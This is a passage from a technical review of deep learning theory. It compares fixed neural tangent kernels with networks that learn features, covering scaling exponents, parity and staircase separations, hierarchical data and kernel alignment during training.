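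This is consistent with Fort and colleagues' measurements, but not with their description of a fast phase followed by a slow one. A quantity that falls as a power law shrinks by the same factor between epochs 1 and 4 as between epochs 50 and 200. Its curve looks like a sudden drop followed by slow progress on a linear time axis, but is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Vyas and colleagues found that a slightly richer fixed model also failed to match the network's scaling. This model adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion at initialisation, which lets the NTK change in a limited way.

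### Which tasks gain a better exponent

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, asked when a changing kernel improves the exponent and when it only lowers error by a constant factor. Their theory covers training on a stream of new examples, so a longer run also uses more data.

With a fixed kernel, training for time t learns the modes with eigenvalues above about 1/t, which are the first t^(1/a) modes. The target's power in the remaining modes falls as t^(−s), where s = (b − 1)/a. The target's RKHS norm is finite only if s is above 1. Bordelon and colleagues call a task "hard" if s is below 1.

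Their model is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the modes of the initial kernel. On a hard task, the weights must keep growing to fit the target, and the kernel grows with them. If the error falls as t^(−χ), the theory finds that the kernel grows as t^(1 − χ). Training for a time t then has the effect of training a fixed kernel for a time proportional to t^(2 − χ), so χ must equal s(2 − χ). This gives

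χ = 2s/(1 + s).

The exponent almost doubles for very hard tasks, where s is near 0. When s is above 1, the kernel stops growing and the exponent remains s, although feature learning can still reduce the error by a constant factor.

Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on networks with three hidden layers learning functions on a circle. For a ReLU network and a target whose k-th frequency has amplitude k^(−q), s is q − 1/2. The formula predicts that feature learning raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67 when q = 1 but leaves it at 1.5 when q = 2. The measured exponents agreed well with the predictions for both hard and easy targets.

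Real-image tasks appear to be hard. For a convolutional network on a million synthetic MNIST digits, the initial kernel gave s = 0.3, so the predicted exponent was 0.46, and the network's learning curve matched it. For CIFAR-5m, s was about 0.075, so the predicted exponent was 0.14. The network followed this prediction at first but later improved faster. A transformer trained to predict text also had roughly double its lazy exponent early in training, although the theory assumes squared error and the transformer used cross-entropy.

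The later CIFAR-5m result shows a limitation of the model, whose features can only be combinations of the initial ones. Training mainly changes how much weight each receives. The theory also does not predict the exponent of 0.307 that Vyas and colleagues measured, because they trained their networks for many passes over a fixed dataset.

In this theory, χ rises with s, so an architecture with a better exponent than another in the lazy regime also has a better one when both learn features. Bordelon and colleagues therefore suggest that kernels could help to choose architectures, but call for more tests. Extra depth helped Arora and colleagues' networks without pooling but not the corresponding kernels, which is a reason for caution. But that comparison used only one dataset size and did not measure exponents.

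### Features learned one at a time

Other theories derive power laws from features that networks learn during training. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) analyses models that start from very small weights and learn each feature in a sudden step. The waiting time for a feature is inversely proportional to its growth rate. If the growth rates and the correlations in the data both follow power laws, the many small steps add up to a smooth power-law curve.

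In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) derive how the error of the best possible learner falls with data. The target is a network with one hidden layer, whose number of units is proportional to the input dimension d, and the labels are noisy. If the i-th unit's squared output weight is proportional to i^(−b), with b above 1, the units become recoverable one after another, each in a sudden jump, as the number of training examples n grows. About (n/d)^(1/b) units are recoverable, and each contributes an error of order d/n. The total error therefore falls as n^(−(b − 1)/b) until every unit is recoverable, and as 1/n after that. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations agree with it.

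The exponent (b − 1)/b is the same as for kernel regression with noisy labels and a tuned ridge, but b now describes the target's hidden units instead of the modes of a kernel fixed before training. A target can have a few dominant units and still spread its power over many kernel modes. A learner that finds those units then needs far less data than kernel regression.

Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary networks on these targets. With the amount of data fixed, the error was lowest when the width was close to the number of recoverable units, and it rose as the networks got wider. This resembles the width result of Vyas and colleagues but has a different cause. The wider networks fitted noise along directions that the data could not determine. In one of the main cases, these wider networks had fewer parameters than training examples.

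Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate how much data a network needs before it can learn a target, without solving for the whole learning curve. The number of examples required is roughly proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that a network with random weights already resembles the target. They approximate this probability by comparing a few simple ways the hidden units could represent the target. The method is heuristic, but it reproduces several known exponents.

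These theories all take as inputs which features matter for the target and how quickly their importance declines. Researchers choose both for artificial targets, but nobody knows how to calculate them for photographs and text before training. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still describes the contribution of learning dynamics to scaling as opaque, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists predicting scaling laws as an open problem.

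## Tasks that networks learn and fixed kernels cannot learn efficiently, 2019–2026

Fixed kernels need several times more data than trained networks to halve their error on images. The gap is far larger on some artificial targets, and theorists can prove why, using the fact that a kernel's features do not depend on the labels.

### The counting argument

After training on n inputs, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the n functions K(xᵢ, ·). The labels affect only the weights, so every possible prediction function lies in a space V of at most n dimensions that the inputs determine.

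Now take N possible targets φ₁, …, φ_N that are independent in the sense used for modes, each with an average square of one. Let Pφⱼ be the function in V closest to φⱼ, and let ‖·‖² stand for the average square. The test error on φⱼ is then at least 1 − ‖Pφⱼ‖². If e₁, …, eₙ are independent functions that span V, each with an average square of one, then

Σⱼ‖Pφⱼ‖² = ΣₖΣⱼ(average of eₖφⱼ)² ≤ n.

The inequality holds because the squared coefficients of a single function eₖ along the targets sum to at most its mean square, which is one. Dividing by N shows that the predictions capture on average at most n/N of the targets' power. The conservation law for learnabilities is similar, but this bound holds however the weights are chosen.

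Parities provide a large number N of uncorrelated target functions. For inputs of d bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, a parity is the product of a chosen set of bits. With 50 bits, there are 230,300 parities of four bits. A kernel with 10,000 examples captures on average at most 4.3% of their power, so its average test error is at least 0.957, compared with 1 for predicting zero. Reducing the average error to 0.5 would take at least 115,150 examples. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all bits alike, so its expected error is the same for every four-bit parity and the average hides no easy cases.

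Just 30 of the examples would almost certainly be enough for an exhaustive search to find the right four-bit parity, because the probability that any wrong one fits all 30 labels is at most 230,299/2³⁰, or about 0.02%. The kernel fails because its n functions are fixed in advance. The bound does not apply to a network that changes its features in response to the labels.

### Climbing a staircase

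A target with several related terms shows how gradient descent finds the relevant bits. Let

f* = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

again with 50 bits, 47 of which are irrelevant. Theorists call this a staircase because each term adds one bit to the term before.

Consider a hidden unit σ(w·x + b) with ReLU activation, b = 0.75 and all its weights at zero. Gradient descent on squared error moves the weight wⱼ in proportion to the average of

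(f* − f) × σ′(w·x + b) × xⱼ,

multiplied by the unit's output weight, which we can take to be 1. Suppose that training alternates between the two layers, and that the output layer fits as much of the target as it can each time the hidden units have responded to a new bit.

| Stage | Unit is active | σ′ | Still to fit | Weight that moves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | 1 | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | w₁, to 1 | 1 |
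| 2 | if x₁ = +1 | (1 + x₁)/2 | x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | w₂, to 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | unless x₁ = x₂ = −1 | (3 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)/4 | x₁x₂x₃ | w₃ | −1/4 |

At each stage the average gradient is zero for all the other weights. At the start, x₂ on its own is uncorrelated with the target, so w₂ does not move on average. Once the unit has learned to respond to x₁, its derivative σ′ contains x₁, and the product x₁x₂ is correlated with the target, so the network can learn the next term.

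With a finite sample, the irrelevant weights also move a little. For 1,000 examples, the random error in each average at stage 1 is about 0.055. Across the 49 weights that should stay still, these errors form a vector of length about 0.38, compared with a signal of 1. To keep this ratio constant, the number of examples must grow in proportion to d. A kernel has to pick out x₁x₂x₃ from 19,600 three-bit parities, and with 1,000 examples it captures at most 5.1% of that term's power on average. The network therefore needs on the order of d examples, while the kernel needs on the order of d³.

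Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved a general version in 2022 for targets that depend on a few bits. They studied two-layer networks with the 1/m factor, which lets hidden units move substantially, and showed that a somewhat looser staircase property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for these networks to learn such targets from order d examples.

Stage 1 matters most, and it works because x₁ alone is correlated with the target, so the initial NTK can learn that part too. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) prove in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that, under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent kernel does at least slightly better than guessing. So even a kernel that predicts badly can indicate whether a network will be able to start learning.

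Without its first two terms, the target is a plain parity with no lower-degree terms to learn first, so every average at stage 1 is zero. Random initial weights of size 1/√d give a k-bit parity a signal of order d^(−(k−1)/2), while the sampling noise is of order 1/√n. A single pass through the data therefore needs about d^(k−1) examples, only a factor of d fewer than a kernel needs. Test error barely changes for most of this pass. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work showing that gradient descent gradually amplifies the relevant bits during such a plateau, although this does not show in performance.

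### Targets that depend on a few directions

Similar results hold for normally distributed inputs in d dimensions. Suppose the target is a polynomial g(u·x) of degree p, which varies only along an unknown direction u. A rotation-invariant kernel cannot exploit this structure, so it still needs on the order of d^p examples.

Gradient descent can find the direction u before it fits g. If the target has no constant or linear part, the leading term of the first gradient for a hidden unit with weights w is proportional to Hw, where H is the average matrix of the target's second derivatives. For g(u·x), H = c·uuᵀ, where c is the average of g″, so Hw = c(u·w)u points along u whatever the initial weights were. For random w of length one, Hw has length of order 1/√d, while the sampling noise has length of order √(d/n). The gradient therefore reveals u above the noise once n is well above d². After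 that, the output layer only has to fit a function of one variable.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved in 2022 that a neural network can learn a degree-p polynomial of r directions in a d-dimensional input from order d²r + dr^p examples, provided that the polynomial's average Hessian, H, involves all r directions. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, this is about 21,600 examples, compared with 100 million for a kernel, ignoring constants. Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari had found a related gap in 2019 for quadratic targets with unlimited data. They showed that if a network has fewer hidden units than the input has dimensions, its linearisation can have a far larger error than the fully trained network.

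If c is zero, the first gradient contains much less information about u. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) studies inputs whose two classes differ only in the phases of their Fourier components. Gradient descent on a stream of new examples failed to find the signal after order d or d² examples, but succeeded after order d³.

Some functions of a single direction are harder still. Shamir shows in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* that targets of the form ψ(w·x), with ψ periodic, are generally difficult for gradient-based methods to learn under a broad class of smooth input distributions, even though simple shallow networks can represent them.

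### Dense parities

When the number of possible targets is very large, a version of the counting argument also applies to gradient descent. At the start of training, the part of a weight's gradient that depends on the target is the average over inputs of the target times g(x) = σ′(w·x + b)xⱼ. For a parity target, this average is the coefficient of g along that parity. The squares of these coefficients over all parities add up to at most 1. There are 2⁵⁰ parities on 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵, and most involve around 25 bits. A typical parity's coefficient is therefore at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and distinguishing it from sampling noise would take on the order of 10¹⁵ examples.

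Gaussian elimination solves the same problem with little more than 50 examples by treating each one as a linear equation modulo 2. Specially designed networks can simulate this procedure, but Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, notes that researchers strongly believe practical networks trained by standard gradient methods cannot learn dense parities efficiently. Learned features therefore have an advantage on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which are too hard for fixed kernels but not for networks trained by these methods.

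### Smooth functions, sparse parities and sawtooths

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, tested kernels and networks on targets at both ends of this range. Their parity experiments compared a four-layer NTK with a two-layer ReLU network of 512 units. The table adds the lower limit that the counting argument sets for the kernel. Predicting zero gives an error of 1.

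| Bits d | Parity size k | Examples n | Lower limit for kernel, 1 − n/N | NTK error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

The kernel does worse than its limit because it divides its n dimensions among parities of many sizes. The network needed fewer examples than the single-pass estimate of d^(k−1), which is 27,000 for four bits out of 30, but it reused its examples many times. Ganguli and Constantinescu state that gradient descent provably learns such parities. The proof they cite, by Margalit Glasgow, covers only the parity of two bits, so the experiments are better evidence for three or four bits.

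The results were very different for smooth functions. On low-frequency cosines, the kernel and a network with 2,048 units had similar errors at small sample sizes, but with 5,000 examples the kernel's error was about 10⁻¹¹ and the network's about 10⁻⁷. The kernel is already biased towards such functions, so feature learning adds little.

Their main theorem is about depth. The tent function on [0, 1] rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second. Applying it L times gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) teeth. Each application takes one layer of two ReLU units, so a narrow network of depth L can represent the sawtooth exactly. But for inputs on a circle, the NTK's eigenvalue at frequency k falls as 1/k² at every fixed depth. The sawtooth's main frequency is 2^(L−1), so its squared RKHS norm grows as 4^L.

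From this, Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that NTK regression needs at least on the order of 4^L examples. They compare this with the minimax rate, the best error that any method can guarantee over all functions that networks of a given depth, width and weight size can represent. A method that achieves this rate needs between L³ and L⁴ examples to reach a fixed error, up to constants and logarithmic factors. At L = 12, 4^L is about 17 million, while L³ is 1,728 and L⁴ is about 21,000.

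The figure of 4^L seems too high for the sawtooth itself, because the proof uses a lower bound for the worst function with the sawtooth's norm. The formula for test error implies that the kernel learns frequencies roughly in order and has to learn about 2^L modes before it reaches the sawtooth's frequency, so on the order of 2^L examples should be enough. At L = 12 that is 4,096, which leaves no clear gap. At L = 20 it is about a million, compared with 8,000 to 160,000 for the network. The gap is still exponential in L, but it becomes clear only at larger L.

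The comparison also concerns what is possible with the data, not what training achieves. From a depth of about five, none of Ganguli and Constantinescu's networks learned the sawtooth. They tried different widths, residual connections, activation functions and optimisers, but every run ended with an error near 1/12, the same as always predicting the average. The sawtooth therefore shows that composition can make a function hard for a kernel to learn, but not that gradient descent makes use of that composition.

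### A gap under every input distribution

The counting argument depends on the input distribution, because targets that are independent under one distribution may not be under another. For example, if only ten inputs could occur, most kernels could learn any parity from ten examples. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, an open problem posed at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether the advantage of networks disappears if the learner has to succeed under every distribution.

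They measured fixed features by dimension complexity, the smallest number of features for which, for every target in the class, some weighted sum has the correct sign on every input. Unlike the counting argument, this requires only the sign to be right, but on all inputs. The question was whether any class that a natural network learns under all distributions must have a dimension complexity of at most a constant times the training time.

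*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) gives a class of functions that can be learned with far fewer statistical queries than the number of features any fixed feature map would need. Statistical query algorithms access the data only through averages of limited precision. Each input has B blocks of B² bits. Each block has a hidden conjunction, a list of bits that must have particular values, and the label is +1 if at least one block satisfies its conjunction. Any fixed feature map for this class needs at least 2^(cB) features, for some constant c > 0. But if about half the labels are positive, at least one conjunction must hold on a share of order 1/B of the inputs. An algorithm can therefore find a rule within that block that is slightly better than guessing, then combine many such rules. The number of queries grows as 2^(B^(2/3)), apart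 from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Barzilai showed that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class in two training stages. Each hidden unit receives the bits of a single block and their negations. The first stage is a single update that moves each hidden weight by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged if its gradient is zero. Random noise added to the biases for each example makes a few units active on only a small set of positive examples.

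A block of four bits shows what such a unit learns. Suppose the conjunction is "bit 1 is 1 and bit 2 is 0", and a unit was active on two examples whose blocks were 1011 and 1001. The step raises the weight of every statement about a bit that was true in at least one of them. Three statements were true in neither: "bit 1 is 0", "bit 2 is 1" and "bit 4 is 0". Exactly four statements are true of any block, so the unit's input is now roughly a constant minus the number of these three that hold. In effect, the unit counts possible violations of the conjunction, giving 3 for 0110 and 0 for 1001. The count is 1 for 1000, even though that block satisfies the conjunction, because both examples ended in 1. A third example ending in 0 would correct this.

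In the second stage, the hidden layer stays fixed and stochastic gradient descent trains the output weights, which is a convex problem. Barzilai proves that some combination of the counters approximates all the conjunctions, and that the second stage finds one nearly as good. The total training time is at most

exp(O(B^(2/3) log²(B/ε)))

for an expected error of ε under any input distribution. For large B, the number of fixed features required therefore grows faster than any power of the training time.

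### What the theorem leaves open

Barzilai describes the open question as resolved. This is true of the informal version, which asks about natural gradient-based training, but Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, also give a formal version that specifies a fully connected ReLU network and plain stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai's network is not fully connected, because its architecture already reflects the division into blocks, and its first training step adds noise and uses only the signs of the gradients. He leaves open whether plain stochastic gradient descent can achieve a comparable result.

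The advantage is also only asymptotic. If we set the unspecified constants to 1 and take ε = 0.1, 2^B exceeds the bound on training time only when B is above about 300 million. The proof requires a very large number of hidden units because useful ones arise by chance.

Dimension complexity is also a demanding standard for fixed features. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) proves that the number of features can be exponentially smaller if the feature map is random and only has to work with high probability. *The Power of Random Features* (2025) shows that if mini-batch gradient descent can learn a model without any assumption about the distribution, then with high probability a combination of polynomially many random features can also approximate the target. The number of features depends on the training steps and the numerical precision. Barzilai's theorem is compatible with this because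 it rules out only small feature maps that represent every target exactly. It does not show that random features would predict badly on most inputs.

Barzilai also writes that earlier results all assumed a specific input distribution. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), by Allen-Zhu and Li, is at least a partial exception. It proves that residual networks can learn a class of functions under any distribution, and compares their test error with that of kernels given the same number of examples. It does not bound dimension complexity, as the newer theorem does.

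### Do natural data resemble these targets?

Images and text seem to have parts made of smaller parts, which suggests they resemble staircases. The random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta, Favero and others developed from 2023, generates artificial data with this structure. A class label expands into a short string of symbols, each symbol expands into a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has q interchangeable expansions, or synonyms. The learner is given only the bottom level and has to recover the class.

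Deep convolutional networks need about C·q^L examples to learn a hierarchical task with C classes and L levels, where each symbol can expand in q ways. With eight classes, four levels and four possible pairs of symbols for each expansion, there are about 8.6 billion possible inputs, each 16 symbols long, but the estimate is only 2,048 examples. Pairs that expand the same symbol have the same correlation with the class, so a network can detect that they belong together and treat them as one symbol. This leaves a shorter problem with one level fewer. As with staircase functions, learning cannot start unless the low-level patterns have some correlation with the label. Ganguli and Constantinescu cite this work as evidence that deep networks need fewer examples than kernels on hierarchical data.

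Some evidence suggests that real data have this hierarchical structure. Favero used similar grammars in a theory of diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The theory implies that the number of examples needed to learn such a grammar grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data. It also predicts a sudden transition during generation, which he confirmed for both images and text. These tests support hierarchy in the data, but they do not measure how much worse a fixed kernel performs because of it.

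Ghorbani and colleagues examined that loss for images in 2020. They proved that high dimension harms kernels much less if the inputs vary mostly along the same directions as the target, and suggested that images have this property. Adding noise that weakened the property reduced the accuracy of kernels much more than that of networks. This would explain why fixed kernels can exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but stay at chance on a four-bit parity. The features that a kernel learns first already show much of what identifies an object in a photograph, but in a parity no bit is more prominent than another and none is informative by itself.

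## Networks whose kernel changes during training, 2018–2026

Networks outperform fixed kernels most clearly when their features adapt to the labels, as they do on staircase functions and sparse parities. A theory of this advantage must let the kernel change during training while keeping the simplicity of the infinite-width limit. It must also explain when that change helps, because in the eigenfunction experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the networks' kernels changed and the networks predicted less accurately than fixed kernels.

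### Infinite width with moving features

Suppose the factor 1/√m in front of the sum is replaced with 1/m in the earlier network, which has one hidden layer and learns a single example with label 1. Under the old factor, each active unit moved 2/√m. Under the new one, the active units with positive output weights must move about 3.2 at every width, compared with starting signals typically around 1. During training, nearly all the active units with negative output weights switch off. These units make up a quarter of the network, so the share of active units falls from a half to a quarter, and the first-layer kernel K₁(x, x) halves. The learning rate must grow in proportion to m, or training would slow down without limit as the width increases.

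As the number of units m grows, the sum over units becomes an average over a distribution of units, and training moves that distribution. The units affect one another only through the network's output, which depends on the distribution as a whole. Physicists call such a description mean-field. Mei and co-authors, Chizat and Bach, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden developed it for shallow networks in 2018. Geiger and co-authors (2020) and Yang and Hu (2021) extended it to networks of any depth. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterisation sets each layer's initial scale and learning rate so that training changes every hidden layer by order one.

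Chizat and colleagues showed that, at finite width, the scale of the output also affects how far the weights move during training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from that work, in which a network of 200 ReLU units is trained to match a network of three on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the 200 weight vectors grow and cluster around the directions of the three target units, while with a multiplier of 30 they hardly move.

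The mean-field limit is harder to use than the lazy limit. Its equations are nonlinear, so in general the trained network has no formula comparable to the kernel regression formula in the lazy limit.

### Whether the lazy limit has features

Simon and colleagues criticise the fixed-kernel, or lazy, limit for its lack of feature learning. They write that researchers dispute the exact definition of feature learning but agree that it requires at least some change in a network's hidden signals for a given input. These signals stay at their initial values in the lazy limit, so Simon and colleagues suggest that this limit is "not the right one to study".

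St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object that this applies to individual hidden units, and that each unit's change may vanish while the change in the whole layer does not. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of text8, a body of English text, and measured how much the last hidden layer changed.

| | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
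|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole layer's change | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in a single unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |

These networks were probably not close to the lazy limit. In that limit, each unit in a layer of width m changes by order 1/√m, so as the width grows, individual units should change less and the norm of the whole layer's change should stay constant. In the table, both quantities rise with width.

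St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden signals changes during training. Their proof keeps the last hidden layer finite while the other layers become infinitely wide, which is not the usual limit. If the last layer widens too, the inner product is of order m, where m is the width, but changes only by order one. At a width of 10,000, that is about one part in ten thousand. The output weights combine these small changes into a large change in the output, but anyone who reuses the hidden layer for another task gets almost exactly the random layer that training started from.

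Yang and Hu tested that kind of reuse with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. They used embeddings from networks trained to predict words from their neighbours to solve analogies. St-Arnaud and colleagues report that the embeddings from the infinite-width NTK scored close to zero and those from the maximal update limit scored much higher. They attribute the NTK's failure to the network's single linear hidden layer, which gives any two words unrelated initial embeddings, and point out that ReLU layers make them correlated. But each word has its own input coordinate, so the inputs for any two distinct words have an inner product of zero. By their own formula, a ReLU layer then gives every pair the same correlation, 1/π or about 0.32. These embeddings still don't indicate which words are alike, so Simon and colleagues' criticism holds.

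### How a kernel turns towards its target

A network with one hidden unit and no activation function is enough to show how training changes a kernel:

f(x) = a(w·x).

Its derivative is w·x with respect to a, and ax with respect to w. The NTK is therefore

K(x, x′) = a²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′).

The first term treats all directions alike, while the second adds weight along w only. Suppose that the inputs are whitened, so that they have variance one in every direction, and that the target is sβ·x, where β has length one. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives

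da/dt = w·(sβ − aw) and dw/dt = a(sβ − aw).

While the weights are small, aw is negligible compared with sβ, so w moves only along β. Both a and w·β soon grow as exp(st). The other components of w keep their initial values, so w turns towards β.

The difference a² − ‖w‖² stays constant throughout training. From a small start, a² and ‖w‖² therefore end up nearly equal, and the final kernel is

K(x, x′) = s[x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′)].

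Its eigenvalue is 2s along β and s in every other direction. The table shows the training of a network with s = 1, where a starts at 0.001 and w starts perpendicular to β with length 0.001.

| Time | Share of the target learned | Kernel's weight along β, relative to an unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0002% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.99 |
| 7.6 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 2.00 |

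The kernel reaches its final shape by time 3, when the loss has barely changed. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. From then on, only the kernel's overall size grows, which affects how fast the network trains but not the solution it reaches. That solution is the kernel regression solution for the network's own final NTK. A network can therefore learn features and still be a kernel machine whose kernel depends on the data.

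Silent alignment depends on small initial weights. The kernel aligns in a time of about 1/s, whatever the size of those weights, while the loss falls only after about log(s/σ₀²)/s, where σ₀² is the initial variance of the weights. Starting the example from weights a hundred times smaller would delay the halfway point from 7.6 to 12.2 without delaying the alignment. In networks with three or more layers, both times grow as the same power of the initial scale, so the theory no longer guarantees a gap between them, although the alignment still came first in simulations.

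The data must also be close to whitened. Otherwise w first turns towards Σβ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and later has to turn towards β. Suppose two directions have variances of 10 and 1 and the target depends on them equally. Early in training, w points about 6° away from the high-variance direction, but it has to end at 45°. It makes most of that turn while the loss is falling, so the kernel's shape changes while the network is still learning the target.

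Atanasov and colleagues looked for silent alignment in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of zeros and ones from MNIST. The kernel aligned at around time 50, before the loss began to fall at around time 300. Regression with the final NTK, but not the initial one, described the network's predictions well. A Wide ResNet trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images showed similar signs. On unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel matched the network less closely, though still far better than the initial kernel did. Vyas and colleagues' after-kernels later matched their networks' learning curves on ordinary images, so silent alignment can't be the only way to get such agreement.

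### Alignment speeds up training

Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, asked what alignment does for a network. They began with a model that is not a network at all, in which gradient descent adjusts the kernel's features directly to reduce the next step's training loss. If the features learn at rate γ, the kernel matrix ends at

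K∞ = K₀ + γyyᵀ,

where K₀ is its initial value. The added term raises the kernel's weight along the labels y, and so speeds up the decay of the error in that direction.

They then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 500 units to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Its training loss fell faster than it would have with the initial kernel, even after they scaled that kernel up to the size of the final one, so the speedup came partly from the change in the kernel's shape.

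The kernel aligns more strongly with the target in deeper networks. In a linear network with L layers of weights, the final kernel is L times as large along the target direction β as in any other direction. For 100-dimensional whitened inputs, the kernel-target alignment would rise from 0.10 initially to 0.20 with two layers and 0.71 with ten. Shan and Bordelon found that alignment was also stronger in deeper ReLU networks.

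Shan and Bordelon also found that networks with several outputs develop a separate kernel for each. In the infinite-width lazy limit, all ten digit classes share one kernel. In a trained network, the kernel for each class aligned more closely with that class's labels than with the others'. Linear networks cannot develop this specialisation. For ReLU networks and tightly clustered classes, Shan and Bordelon's approximate theory predicts that the specialised part of each kernel grows about twice as fast along its own class's labels as along the others'.

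### Calculating an adaptive kernel

Theorists have also tried to derive the trained kernel of a nonlinear network from its architecture and data. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, present two versions of such a theory. Both assume that the network is trained by gradient descent with added noise until the distribution of its weights stops changing. Both describe the kernel of the hidden signals, called the NNGP kernel, instead of the NTK. This kernel depends on the labels if n and the width m grow in proportion, but not if m goes to infinity with n fixed.

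In the simpler version, the labels change the kernel only by multiplying it by a number Q. In kernel regression, multiplying K by Q has the same effect on the average prediction as dividing the ridge δ by Q. This version can therefore describe a network that regularises more or less strongly, but not one that learns a new direction. The more flexible version lets individual similarities change. The kernel and the network's fit to each example then depend on each other, so one has to solve for both together.

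These calculations give the average and spread of a network's outputs at the end of training on a particular training set, so they do not show when the network learns each part of the target. The clearest results on the course of training concern linear networks and the scaling exponents of Bordelon and colleagues. Simon and colleagues write that each solvable model with changing features describes only part of what networks do, and that no unified framework has emerged.

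### Alignment without better predictions

The linear network's kernel aligns with the target during training, yet the network generalises no better than its initial kernel. This is a counterexample to the suggestion, made by many researchers, that kernel alignment explains why trained networks generalise better than their initial kernels. As Atanasov and colleagues note, the network ends at the smallest weight vector that fits the data, and kernel regression with its initial kernel, x·x′, gives the same solution. The kernel aligns only with the part of β that lies in the span of the training inputs. With 50 examples in 100 dimensions, both methods miss about half of the target's power on average, although the network's kernel has doubled its weight along the part of β in that span.

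The kernel also aligns with random labels, which leave the network nothing to generalise. In Shan and Bordelon's theory of two-layer ReLU networks with a single output, the kernel grows much faster along such labels than in a typical direction. Alignment with the training labels therefore need not lower test error, as the eigenfunction experiments also showed. Shan and Bordelon studied the kernel only on the training set and left its effect on generalisation to later work.

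### When sparse features do harm

In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022), Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues tried to explain why very wide fully connected networks classify images better in the lazy regime than in the feature-learning regime. They compared the two regimes on random target functions with no preferred direction on a d-dimensional sphere. The target's power in each mode of degree k falls as k^(−2ν − d + 1), so a larger ν means a smoother target.

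For the lazy regime they used the NTK of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without a ridge. For the feature-learning regime they used a mean-field network that fits the data with the smallest total size of output weights, which is what a very small amount of weight decay selects. Such a network needs no more than n distinct hidden units, however wide it is. The test error falls as n^−β, with

lazy: β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1),

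feature learning: β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1).

If 2ν is below d + 2, the exponents are equal. In three or more dimensions, the lazy network has the better exponent for smoother targets. The table gives both exponents for a very smooth target.

| Dimension d | Lazy | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 1.03 |

In ten dimensions, ten times as much data would divide the lazy network's error by 167 and the other network's by only 22.

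The difference comes from the pieces that make up each prediction. A ReLU unit has a crease where it switches on, which runs across the sphere, and a sum of at most n units keeps those creases. The NTK's prediction averages over infinitely many units, which smooths most of the creases away. Petrini and colleagues derived the exponents from asymptotic arguments, not a full proof, and checked them with simulations.

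The result depends on the target having no preferred direction. If the target varies along only a few directions, concentrating the hidden units there helps. For images, Petrini and colleagues propose that the relevant smoothness is along small deformations, such as a slight stretch, which rarely change what a picture shows. On benchmark datasets, the predictions of lazy fully connected networks varied less under such deformations than those of networks that learned features. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not change the smoothness while holding everything else fixed. The explanation also concerns fully connected networks, whereas modern image architectures do benefit from feature learning.

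### The amount of change and its usefulness

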